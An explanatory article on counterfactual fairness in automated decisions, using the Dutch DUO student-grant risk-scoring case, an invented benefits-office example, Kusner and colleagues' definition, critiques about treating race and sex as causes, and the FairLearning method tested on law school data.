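# Counterfactual fairness in automated decisions, and how to apply it when only some actions are allowed

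## Causal models, counterfactuals and decision rules

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or pay a benefit. A decision meets the standard if the same person would have received it had they belonged to a different group, by race or sex for example, and had everything that membership affects changed accordingly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard for machine learning, which fits prediction rules to data, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They used the theory of causal models associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, because a claim about what would have happened to someone requires an account of what causes what. Anyone who applies the standard also needs a rule for acting on predictions, and law, budgets and staffing usually limit which actions an organisation can take in a given case.

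### Inputs that carry the attribute

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. Law or policy determines which characteristics are protected, and the method uses that list. A system can still disadvantage a group when A is left out of its inputs, an approach Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness. A Dutch fraud-detection system that left out A disadvantaged one group for more than ten years.

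Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays it, used a scoring rule to look for students who had falsely claimed to have moved out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) reproduce the rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The rule assigned points for the combination of a student's age and distance from the parental address, then multiplied them by a factor for type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational level down to 0.8 for university. An 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived a few streets from home scored 100 × 1.2 = 120. A 22-year-old at a university on the other side of the country scored 15 × 0.8 = 12. (Some students also received a correction that depended on their age when they registered at the new address.) DUO treated scores of 60 or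 more as high risk.

This rule did not use migration background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) nevertheless found that, in 2014 data covering almost 250,000 students, those with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to fall into the high-risk categories. Two of the rule's inputs, education level and distance from parents, explain the difference. Students with a non-European migration background made up 22 percent of everyone receiving the grant, but 63.3 percent of those at the lowest vocational level and 13.2 percent of those at university. They also made up more than two in five of the students living within a kilometre of their parents, and about one in nine of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because these students tended to be older and the rule gave older students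 fewer points, but the effect was too weak to cancel the other two.

An input of this kind is a proxy, which Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) defines as a feature correlated with something the algorithm does not include. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples, and distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature carries the information, from complex ones, where several features carry it jointly. The DUO inputs acted as both simple and complex proxies. Among students aged 23 or 24 at the lowest vocational level, 65.8 percent had a non-European migration background, against 11.3 percent of university students aged 19 or 20. An office that removes its most informative input may therefore keep much of the same information in the remaining inputs.

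The government apologised in March 2024. Amnesty International reports that in October of that year a district court annulled DUO's withdrawal of one student's grant because a discriminatory risk profile had led to the check. The state later set aside 80 million euros for compensation, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*.

The case also shows the difference between a prediction and a decision. A prediction estimates something unknown, here whether a student had misused the grant, while a decision is an action, here opening an investigation or sending an inspector to the door. DUO's rule produced only the estimate, and employees then chose whom to check. Among students the rule had placed at high risk, they selected those with a non-European migration background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin, and over the whole population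 6.2 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was the cause, and pointed out that work instructions, such as one that exempted student houses from visits, could have contributed. An audit of the score alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed most of the disparity. From here on, Y is the outcome being predicted, D is the decision, and a decision policy π is the rule that gives each case an action, or a probability for each action.

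### Causal models

Figures like these show that the inputs and the attribute are correlated, but not what would have happened to a particular student if her background had been different, since she might have lived near her parents anyway. Answering that question requires a structural causal model, which is a set of structural equations describing how each variable arises from its causes and from background factors that nobody observes directly. These background factors, called latent factors and written U, differ between people and are not caused by any observed variable. The other observed features are written X.

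A causal graph is the diagram of such a model, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect and no loops. A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through other variables. A proxy for A need not be a descendant of A, because it only has to be correlated with A, and a third variable may cause both. The Dutch auditors measured the correlation between distance from the parental home and migration background. Whether distance is also a descendant of migration background depends on which arrows one can justify.

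An invented case with small numbers makes the machinery easier to follow. A benefits office gives every applicant a score X and approves the claim if X is at least 60. The score follows the equation

X = 50 + U − 10A

where A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and U stands for the applicant's own circumstances so far as they bear on the claim. The ten points might arise because the score rewards an unbroken work record and employers have been slower to hire people from that group. In the graph, arrows run from A and from U into X, and from X into D. The score and the decision are both descendants of A, the decision by way of the score, while U is not. The office's policy, to approve when X ≥ 60, makes no use of A, so it passes the unawareness test just as DUO's rule did.

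An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Kusner and colleagues compare it to an outside agent forcing a value on the system, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. This is easy to picture for a drug dose but harder for race or sex, and some researchers doubt that it makes sense to call these causes at all. Kusner and colleagues answer that setting race or sex to another value is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, randomising the names on job applications changes the race that an employer perceives.

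### The three steps

Ana belongs to the disadvantaged group (A = 1) and her score is 55. The office refuses her claim. Pearl's procedure, which Kusner and colleagues adopt, determines in three steps whether the office would have approved the claim had she belonged to the other group.

1. Infer the latent factors from what was observed (abduction). Ana's score satisfies 55 = 50 + U − 10, so U = 15.
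2. Change the attribute in the model (action). Set A = 0. The equation for the score stays as it is, and so does Ana's U.
3. Recompute everything downstream (prediction). The score becomes 50 + 15 − 0 = 65, which is above 60, and the office approves.

The third step, prediction, means only running the altered equations forward. The name is misleading because the step has nothing to do with predicting Y.

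The full procedure changes A from 1 to 0 in Ana's case, holds U fixed, and recomputes her score before running the office's rule again. A tester who changes only A leaves the score at 55, which still includes the ten-point deduction. The rule does not read A, so it refuses her a second time, and the tester wrongly concludes that group membership made no difference.

A second shortcut is to compare Ana with someone from the other group who has the same score. Suppose Ben has A = 0 and X = 55, and the office refuses him too. His score satisfies 55 = 50 + U, so his U is 5, while Ana's is 15. Ben therefore has a weaker claim than Ana, and refusing both only looks like equal treatment. Kusner and colleagues make this point with the equation X = A + U, under which people from different groups with the same X must differ in U. Comparing them therefore does not isolate the effect of A on either person.

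The ten points change the decision only for people whose U is at least 10 but below 20, because the office approves members of the disadvantaged group when U is at least 20 and everyone else when U is at least 10.

| Latent factor U | Score if A = 1 | Decision | Score if A = 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | refuse | 55 | refuse |
| 15 (Ana) | 55 | refuse | 65 | approve |
| 25 | 65 | approve | 75 | approve |

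All three applicants' scores depend on A, but only the decision about Ana does. The same office can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the requirement applies to scores or to decisions.

Ana's data determine U exactly, which is unusual. Suppose instead that the deduction applies only to group members whose work record actually suffered, and that the office cannot tell who they are. Ana's score of 55 could then mean that she lost ten points and has U = 15, or that she lost none and has U = 5. The first step now gives a probability for each possibility. If she is twice as likely to have lost the points as not, her counterfactual score is 65 with probability two thirds and 55 with probability one third, and the office would have approved her with probability two thirds. This is why definitions in this field usually refer to the distribution of a counterfactual result.

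*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out which steps different questions need. Questions about what is the case, such as what score to expect of an applicant known to have A = 1, don't need the second step. Questions about the effect of an intervention on people in general don't need the first. For example, setting A to 0 for all applicants would give an average score of 50 plus the average of U, which can be worked out without knowing anything about Ana. Only a question about what would have happened to her, given what did happen, needs all three steps. Pearl calls this ordering of questions the ladder of causation, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that each rung requires more data or stronger assumptions than the one below.

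A counterfactual requires an extra assumption, which is the equation itself. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that the three steps define a counterfactual within a structural causal model and don't measure a quantity that exists apart from the model. If the equation deducted 4 points instead of 10, Ana's U would be 9 and her counterfactual score would be 59, so the office would have refused her in either group.

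### Group tests and the question about one person

Most fairness checks in use compare groups. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1). Equality of opportunity requires the same approval rate in each group among people who are actually entitled to the benefit (Y = 1). Equalised odds is stricter and also requires the same rate of mistaken approvals in each group among people who are not entitled.

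These tests have the advantage of needing no structural equations, but those that involve Y require its true value for each case. DUO had this only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. Holstege and colleagues therefore used a demographic parity test, comparing how often each group received a high-risk rating among almost 300,000 students.

A group test cannot show whether the decision about Ana was fair. The benefits office could equalise its approval rates by using a lottery to approve extra members of the disadvantaged group, and Ana might lose. Kusner and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a system discriminates strongly against half the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half, so the average effect of A is zero.

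DUO's own records contain a milder case. In the 2019 data, students with a non-European migration background were rated high-risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Many students who had themselves migrated from outside Europe had parents with no known address, so the rule could not compute a distance and put these students in an "unknown" category with a score of zero. Children of migrants from outside Europe, whose parents did have a Dutch address, were still over-represented in the high-risk categories, by about as much as in 2014.

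## What counterfactual fairness requires

The benefits office refused Ana's claim and would have approved it had she belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues built their definition of counterfactual fairness on comparisons of this kind. They state it for a predictor, Ŷ (pronounced "Y hat"), which is a system's estimate of the outcome Y. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features X = x and group A = a,

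P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every value y and every other value a′ that A could take.

Counterfactual fairness requires that, for a person with features x who belongs to group a, the probability that the prediction would be y is the same whether A is set to a or to a′.

- The vertical bar means "given". What follows it is the person's actual record, which in Ana's case is a score of 55 and membership of the disadvantaged group.
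- A ← a is the intervention that sets A to a. On the left it gives A the value it already has, so the left side describes the actual world.
- U stands for the person's latent factors. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction that comes out when the altered equations run forward with those factors unchanged.
- y is any prediction the system might produce. The equation must hold for each one, so the whole distribution has to match and not only the average.

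The record after the bar is the same on both sides, including A = a. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) mistakenly print A = a′ after the second bar, which turns the definition into a comparison between Ana and people like Ben, who have the same score but different latent factors.

The definition applies to a decision when D replaces Ŷ. Ana's probability of approval is 0 on the left side and 1 on the right, so the office's policy fails. It also fails in the variant where the office cannot tell whether she lost the ten points, because the two sides are 0 and two thirds. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a version for yes-or-no decisions that is easier to picture. Among college applicants of the same race with the same test score, the share the college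 admits must equal the share it would have admitted had their race been different.

A decision rule violates the requirement if even one kind of applicant would get a different decision in the other group. The office's rule fails the requirement even though people with U = 5 or U = 25 would get the same decision in either group.

Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, under which the actual and counterfactual predictions must be identical with probability 1. The two rules can differ when a system adds its own randomness. If an office tossed a separate coin in each world, the chance of approval would be one half in both, which satisfies the definition, but the two results would agree only half the time. Kusner and colleagues kept the looser rule, partly because it is unclear whether such randomness is unfair. The rules are equivalent for a fixed threshold on a recorded score,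 because the actual decision is then certain and the counterfactual decision can have the same distribution only if it is the same decision.

Neither version places any demand on accuracy. An office that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy both.

### Inputs that A does not affect

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to use only inputs that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove in a lemma that Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps of Ana's case.

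If a variable W is not a descendant of A, it comes out the same whether A is a or a′, and so does anything the system computes from W alone. Abduction starts from the same record on both sides of the equation, so it gives the same probabilities for U. The action step sets the value of A and leaves every other equation unchanged. The prediction step then computes W from latent factors and W's other causes, none of which can be A or a descendant of A, because W would then be a descendant too.

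At the benefits office, U is not a descendant of A, so a policy of approving claims when U is at least 10 would be counterfactually fair. Ana's U is 15 in both worlds, so she gets her benefit in both. The office has no record of U, but under its model U = X − 50 + 10A, so it can apply the policy by approving claims when X + 10A is at least 60.

That formula uses both A and one of its descendants, and it is still fair. Moving Ana out of the disadvantaged group raises her score by ten points and removes the ten-point correction, so the total stays at 65. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A predictor may use descendants of A as long as its overall dependence on A disappears, which, as Kusner and colleagues note, will not happen in general. The office's original policy, which has no correction, could also pass if no applicant had a U of at least 10 but below 20,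 because the ten points would then never move anyone across the threshold.

An auditor can check the lemma's condition from the causal graph alone, but cancellation depends on the exact equation. If the true deduction were 4 points, Ana's corrected score would be 65 if she belonged to the group and 59 if she did not, so the office would approve her claim only because of her group.

### Red cars and arrest records

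Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer that sets prices by predicting each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose red cars, X. Members of one racial group, A = 1, are also more likely to drive red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. In the graph, arrows run from A and U into X, and from U into Y. An insurer that charges more for red cars would charge this group more because of their preference in car colour.

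Leaving race out of the data is what causes the trouble. Take a linear version of the case, with X as a scale of preference for red:

X = 2A + U and Y = 3U

Here Y is the cost of a driver's accidents above or below the average, half of all drivers have A = 1, and U has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An ordinary regression finds the straight-line formula that best predicts Y. With X as the only input, that formula is Ŷ = 1.5X − 1.5. For a driver of average aggressiveness (U = 0), it predicts 1.5 inside the group and −1.5 outside it, although the true figure is 0 for both. Without A, the regression cannot separate people who like red because they are aggressive from people who like it for other reasons.

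With A as a second input, the regression gives Ŷ = 3X − 6A. Substituting 2A + U for X gives 3U, so race drops out. Kusner and colleagues prove the same result for any linear model with this graph. The insurer therefore has to record race to stop charging for it, while fairness through unawareness recommends leaving race out.

Recording race does not always help. In the second case, a city wants to estimate crime by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. Its analyst combines a register of residents, which lists each person's neighbourhood (X) and race (A), with police arrest records (Y). A affects X because housing is segregated, and X affects Y because some neighbourhoods are policed more heavily. U covers the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them. The graph is the same as the insurer's, except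 for an added arrow from X to Y.

With the insurer's numbers and Y = 3U + X, a regression on X and A gives Ŷ = 4X − 6A, which equals 4U + 2A. It matches the arrest records perfectly, but it adds 2 to the prediction for every member of the group because of where they live. Equality of opportunity would not remedy this, since it treats Y as the truth about who broke the law, when arrest records only show whom the police caught. A counterfactually fair predictor would use U and leave out the 2A. That predictor is fair only if race does not affect U, which is hard to believe when U includes the policing practices of a segregated city.

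The insurer's regression worked because accidents did not depend on race. When the outcome depends on A, even a perfect prediction can be unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. Prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from one group, and people without jobs default more often, so some borrowers default because of their group. A bank that predicted every default correctly would pass the employers' prejudice on to those borrowers. Under the definition, the bank should look for predictors of default that do not depend on A.

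Kusner and colleagues admit that this may seem unfair to the bank, which bears a cost it did not create. A fair loan also does not stop customers from avoiding a business because a woman owns it. They believe, but do not show, that fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so reduce the prejudice over time.

### Why equal averages are not enough

A weaker requirement would be that the approval rate is the same whether A is set to 1 or to 0 for everybody. The system mentioned earlier, which favours half the individuals and harms the other half, would meet it. If 50 of 100 applicants would be approved only if they belonged to the disadvantaged group, and the other 50 only if they did not, either intervention produces 50 approvals, but the policy violates counterfactual fairness for all 100.

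Such exact cancellation may seem unlikely in a real office, but Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who assumes it is unlikely is already making a claim about what would have happened to individuals. They prefer to state such claims openly.

Average comparisons can also make a fair policy look biased when an auditor matches people on their recorded features. Under the corrected policy, the office approves Ana and refuses Ben, who has the same score of 55 but a weaker claim. An auditor who compares applicants with equal scores would wrongly conclude that the policy favours Ana's group.

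Demographic parity also compares averages, and researchers disagree about how much it differs from counterfactual fairness in practice. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are nearly equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies this.

### What the user has to decide

A causal graph can reveal a gap in the list of protected attributes. Suppose race is on the list and mother's race is not. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect, so the lemma would allow a predictor to use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the list rather than the definition, and say the list should normally include the causes of a protected attribute too.

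The definition also counts every causal path from A to the prediction, though a user may find some of them acceptable. Ana lost ten points because of gaps in her work record. Someone who thinks it is fair to score a work record, whatever produced it, would keep her score at 55 when changing A and would not consider the refusal unfair. Whether the refusal was unfair therefore depends on a moral judgement that can't be derived from the model's equations.

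Kusner and colleagues allow for such judgements with a path-dependent version of the definition. The user lists the unfair paths, and features on none of them keep their actual values. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as the applicant's own, so they accept a difference that arises only through that choice.

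Nilforoshan and colleagues work through the calculation for a single path. In their model of a college, race (A) affects an applicant's educational opportunities (E). Those opportunities affect preparation for college (M) and the score on an admissions test (T), and preparation also affects the score. The committee makes its decision (D) knowing only race and test score. It may accept that race influences admissions through preparation but object to the path A → E → T → D, which can reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test.

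To isolate that path, we start with the applicant's actual values, change A, and recompute E. We pass the new E only to the test score, T, so M keeps its actual value. We then compute a new T from the new E and the actual M, and apply the committee's rule to the new T and the applicant's actual race. We use the actual race in this last step because the direct arrow from A to D is not on the path being tested. A committee could therefore take race into account directly, as affirmative action does, and still pass.

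An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose good opportunities add 10 points to an applicant's preparation and, through coaching, another 5 to the test score. The score otherwise equals preparation, and the committee admits anyone who reaches 60. Two applicants from a disadvantaged group had poor opportunities but would have had good ones if they had belonged to the other group.

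| Preparation | Actual score | Score if every path counts | Score if only the coaching path counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 57, reject | 72, admit | 62, admit |
| 52 | 52, reject | 67, admit | 57, reject |

Rejecting the applicant with a preparation of 57 is unfair by either standard, but rejecting the one with 52 is unfair only if the college is also responsible for the effect of poor schooling on preparation.

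Nilforoshan and colleagues' definition of path-specific fairness also lets the user choose a summary of people's features, and requires the average decision to stay the same among people who share the same summary. If the summary is the full record and every path counts, the result is counterfactual fairness. If the summary is race alone, the college need only keep each group's admission rate unchanged, and gains for some members can again hide losses for others.

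The remaining decision is how much difference to permit. The 2017 definition demands exact equality. *When Worlds Collide*, a follow-up by Russell, Kusner and colleagues, relaxes this and looks for predictors that are nearly fair under several competing causal models. A tolerance τ of 10 points would pass the benefits office's score in Ana's case, because her score changes by exactly 10, yet that change turns a refusal into an approval. So a tolerance means little unless its user specifies whether it applies to the score, the probability of an action or the benefit that results from the action. An auditor could instead limit the probability that a person would have received a different decision, given the one they actually received. Kusner and colleagues consider that measure useful for judging an existing process but awkward for designing a new one, because a new process has not yet made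 any decisions.

### Whether race or sex can take another value

Counterfactual fairness assumes that A ← a′ means something when A is race or sex. Many statisticians have doubted this on practical grounds. In the tradition of Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, a cause is something that one could at least in principle apply to a person or withhold, and nobody can do that with race. Timing is also a problem, because people acquire a racial status at birth and nearly everything else about them comes later. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, illustrates this with a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New York treated white men. The make-up changed how others saw him, but a Murphy who had been white all his life would have had a different upbringing, education and manner, and it is hard to say what would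 make him the same person.

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, thinks that the practical difficulty distracts from a deeper one. Race can be varied while the person stays otherwise identical only if it is reduced to outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. On the constructivist view, which most scholars of the subject say they hold, those signs mark out a group only because slavery, segregation and other practices attached consequences to them. She concludes that race cannot be an isolated treatment, and that discrimination cannot be the effect of that treatment.

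Kohler-Hausmann instead proposes that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as cowardice, that both describe and evaluate. To call an action discriminatory is to say that it draws, in a morally objectionable way, on what a social category consists of. Making that judgment requires an account of the category and a theory of justice. Kohler-Hausmann leaves both to others, and so offers no replacement test that an office could run.

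It also applies less directly to counterfactual fairness than to some other methods. Kohler-Hausmann's main example is the audit study, in which researchers send out matched applicants or applications that differ only in signs of race. Kusner and colleagues instead hold fixed only what A does not affect, and let schooling, address and work record change. But if A is changed from birth, very little remains to hold fixed, and it becomes doubtful that U still identifies Ana in the other world.

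Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex violate modularity, an assumption behind causal graphs. Under modularity, each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the rest. Their first example is a graph with causal arrows linking "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in papal infallibility and the resurrection. If modularity held, every Catholic could give up Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, and the word "Catholic" would still mean what it means today. They argue that this is absurd because those practices and beliefs are part of what being Catholic is, rather than causes or effects of it.

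Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive. Causes come before their effects, while the parts of a thing exist together with it, as the atoms in a water molecule do. Removing one hydrogen atom produces a hydroxide ion rather than water with an altered property.

They make the same claim about sex. The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait separate from the social fact that mathematics is "a male-y thing". To show why this matters morally, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes, while a great deal depends on sex. A causal graph shows the social patterns that make sex matter as effects of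 sex. If they are right, nobody can isolate the effect of sex by removing the choice of department, and Kusner and colleagues' verdict on Berkeley relies on a distinction that does not exist.

This argument weakens path-specific fairness most, since that definition has to change some of A's effects while keeping others. The full definition changes A for one person and lets all of A's effects change accordingly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine people who depart from the usual pattern, such as a Catholic who never goes to Mass, but their objection is about the category. A modeller at the benefits office would still have to decide whether Ana's broken work record is an effect of her group membership or part of what that membership consists of. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to tell the two apart.

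Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theory of race a counterfactual about race needs. Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing for the counterfactual to vary. Constructivists hold that race is real as a product of social hierarchy, but Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it separately from that hierarchy. The remaining view, that race is a biological trait, fits the mathematics, but they reject it as scientifically outdated.

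They also argue that there is no neutral way to choose the counterfactual world. To judge whether a student named Nora would have been admitted if she were not Latina, someone has to decide which imagined worlds are similar enough to the actual one, and people with different experiences of society will decide differently. Drawing a causal graph involves the same choice, because someone has to decide what the variables are and which ones stay fixed.

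Kasirzadeh and Smart wrongly describe the definition as changing race while everything else about the individual remains the same, when it lets all the descendants of A change. But they also ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race, and that question applies to the definition as Kusner and colleagues wrote it. Rather than call for a ban, Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions to answer first, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

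### Replies to the objection

The dispute remains open. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites both the critics and Weinberger's 2022 defence of using structural causal models to analyse racial discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race stands for a bundle of more specific changes. They add that a claim of unfairness already presupposes a plausible causal chain from race to the outcome, even if nobody could carry out the change. A ← a′ therefore has a meaning only once someone has specified the bundle, and different bundles can lead to different verdicts. Suppose that four of Ana's ten lost points come from employers' reactions to her name and six from the schools in her neighbourhood. Changing only the name raises her score to 59, and the office still refuses her. Changing the schools as well raises it to 65. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject Kusner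 and colleagues' reply as a convenience, arguing that nobody can say what the perception of race is without first settling what race is. At the least, an office that uses the definition should write down which changes its A ← a′ includes.

A second reply is to vary perceived race instead of race. Kohler-Hausmann credits the clearest statement of this reply to the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin. The treatment is now the decision-maker's perception, formed at a particular moment, that a candidate is black or white. Researchers can vary this perception by changing a name or, as Nilforoshan and colleagues mention, by masking a person's appearance. Timing is no longer a difficulty, because the candidate's education and record precede the perception and researchers can hold them constant.

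This reply leaves a well-defined question about direct treatment, but it excludes any effect race had before that moment, including the indirect effects that counterfactual fairness was meant to catch. Ana's ten lost points are treated as a fixed fact about her. The office's policy uses no information about her group, so varying how the office perceives her would not change the decision, and the policy would pass. DUO's scoring rule would pass for the same reason.

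Even the narrower question may be less clear than it seems. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that people do not perceive race separately from everything else about a person. They cite experiments in which people saw the same push as more violent when the person pushing was black, and more often classified someone as white when that person wore high-status clothes. Names that suggest a black applicant also prompt beliefs about income and criminal record.

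They illustrate this with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. With the hat and warts, people see a witch casting a spell. Without them, they see a woman talking to herself. The anthropologist has therefore changed the action people perceive as well as the woman's status, though she may think she has varied only the status.

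The same difficulty arises in a study of prosecutors. If seeing a defendant as black comes with assumptions about criminal history, researchers must decide whether those assumptions are part of perceiving race or a separate factor to remove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that this decision depends on a view of what equal treatment requires, and that researchers should state that view openly. They do not conclude that testing is impossible.

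The third reply avoids changing the attribute. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024), which shares an author with the 2017 definition, uses backtracking counterfactuals. These keep every equation and the person's group fixed, and describe how the starting conditions, the latent factors, would have had to differ for the person to get another result. The method does not need modularity because it does not intervene on any mechanism.

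Bynum and colleagues give the example of an employer who makes an offer to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Minority candidates must therefore be qualified to get the job, while majority candidates need not be. The unfairness is this difference in opportunity, which we can describe without imagining anyone in another group. Bynum and colleagues' group-level criterion requires the circumstances under which people get a given result to have the same distribution in each group.

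At the benefits office, the method would calculate the U that Ana needs for approval as a member of her own group. She needs at least 20, while people outside the group need only 10, so the disadvantage appears as a higher threshold.

This reply does not answer the original question of whether the office would have approved Ana had she belonged to the other group. It still needs a causal model that includes group membership. The user must also specify which characteristics a person could have changed, how to weigh different starting conditions, and which variables measure opportunity. At the office, the verdict depends on the choice of variable. Ana's group needs ten more points of U for approval, but this disadvantage does not show in the recorded score X, where everyone needs 60. Bynum and colleagues raise the same issue in their employer example when they ask whether the qualification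 reflects only morally relevant ability or also unequal access to resources.

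## Building a predictor that meets the requirement

The lemma about non-descendants tells the builder of a predictor what to look for: inputs that A does not affect, from which to predict Y as accurately as possible. Few recorded features qualify, so most of the work lies in extracting the part of each feature that A did not produce. The builder has to:

1. decide which attributes are protected and what changing them includes;
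2. draw the causal graph and mark every descendant of A;
3. specify enough of the causal model to infer U from a person's record;
4. train a predictor on U and on the features that are not descendants of A;
5. test whatever the data can test, such as whether the inferred U is unrelated to A.

The third step needs the strongest assumptions, and the available methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

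### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to choose the inputs, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A. The builder needs to know which variables A affects but does not need any equations. This restriction may leave no useful features. The benefits office records only a score, which is a descendant of A, so a Level 1 predictor would give every applicant the same estimate.

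Level 2 adds latent factors, which influence the recorded features without fully determining them. The causal model then gives a probability distribution for U given a person's record. This recovers information from features that A affects, but the latent factors are conjectures based on knowledge of the field. If a college's "ability" factor also reflects poor schooling, the predictor will pass on the effects of that schooling.

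At Level 3, the builder assumes that each feature equals some function of its causes plus an error term. The builder estimates the function, subtracts its value from the recorded feature, and uses the remainder, called the residual, as an input. Suppose U averages 15 in both groups at the benefits office. Scores then average 65 outside the disadvantaged group and 55 inside it. Ana and Ben both scored 55, but her residual is 0 and his is −10, so the residuals correctly place her ten points ahead.

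Level 3 extracts the most information, but it attributes the whole difference between group averages to A. If U happened to average only 10 among the members of Ana's group who applied, their scores would average 50. Ana's residual would be 5, and she would appear 15 points ahead of Ben instead of 10. The method also assumes that membership lowers every member's score by the same number of points, so it fails if the deduction applies only to some members.

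### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues turn these ideas into a training procedure called FairLearning. It starts with a causal model M and a dataset of each person i's group aᵢ, features xᵢ and outcome yᵢ.

1. For each person, draw m values of U from P_M(U | xᵢ, aᵢ), the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with that record.
2. Replace the person's row in the dataset with m rows, each containing the original data and one of the sampled values of U.
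3. Find the parameters θ for which the predictor g_θ has the smallest total error over the enlarged dataset. The predictor may read only U and the features that are not descendants of A.

In the variant of the benefits office example, Ana's score of 55 means U = 15 with probability two thirds and U = 5 with probability one third. With m = 3, a typical draw would give her two rows with U = 15 and one with U = 5, all with her actual outcome. Each row still contains her group and score, but the predictor does not use them. The first step already used them to work out which values of U are plausible.

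When the distribution of U has no convenient formula, the builder can sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk through the possible values. At Level 3 the record determines U, so one row per person is enough. The builder may use the outcome yᵢ to fit the causal model, but not in the first step, because a new applicant's outcome is unknown when the prediction is made.

For a new person, the algorithm infers U from the record, applies the predictor to each plausible value and averages the results. If the predictor returned U itself, Ana's result would be (15 + 15 + 5) / 3, or about 11.7. When U is uncertain, this averaging can make the prediction depend on A again, which matters most once predictions lead to actions. The procedure also requires A for every new case, so an office that does not record group membership cannot use it at Levels 2 or 3.

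### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier college grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They trained on 80 percent of the students and tested on the rest.

They could not use Level 1 because they believed race and sex affect both college grades and LSAT scores. For Level 2, they assumed a latent factor, knowledge (K), that is independent of race and sex and influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. They inferred K for each student and predicted the first-year grade from it. For Level 3, they used race and sex to predict college grades and LSAT scores, then used the two residuals as inputs to the predictor.

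They compared these predictors with one that used every feature and one that left out race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter later tested the same four approaches on the law school data, with somewhat different results. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical gap between predicted and actual grades.

| Predictor | Error in 2017 | Error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 |
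| Race and sex omitted | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the 2017 results, the fair predictors had errors 5 to 6 percent higher than the predictor that used all features. Level 3 had lower error than Level 2, as expected from its stronger assumptions. In the rerun, Level 3 even had lower error than the predictor that left out race and sex.

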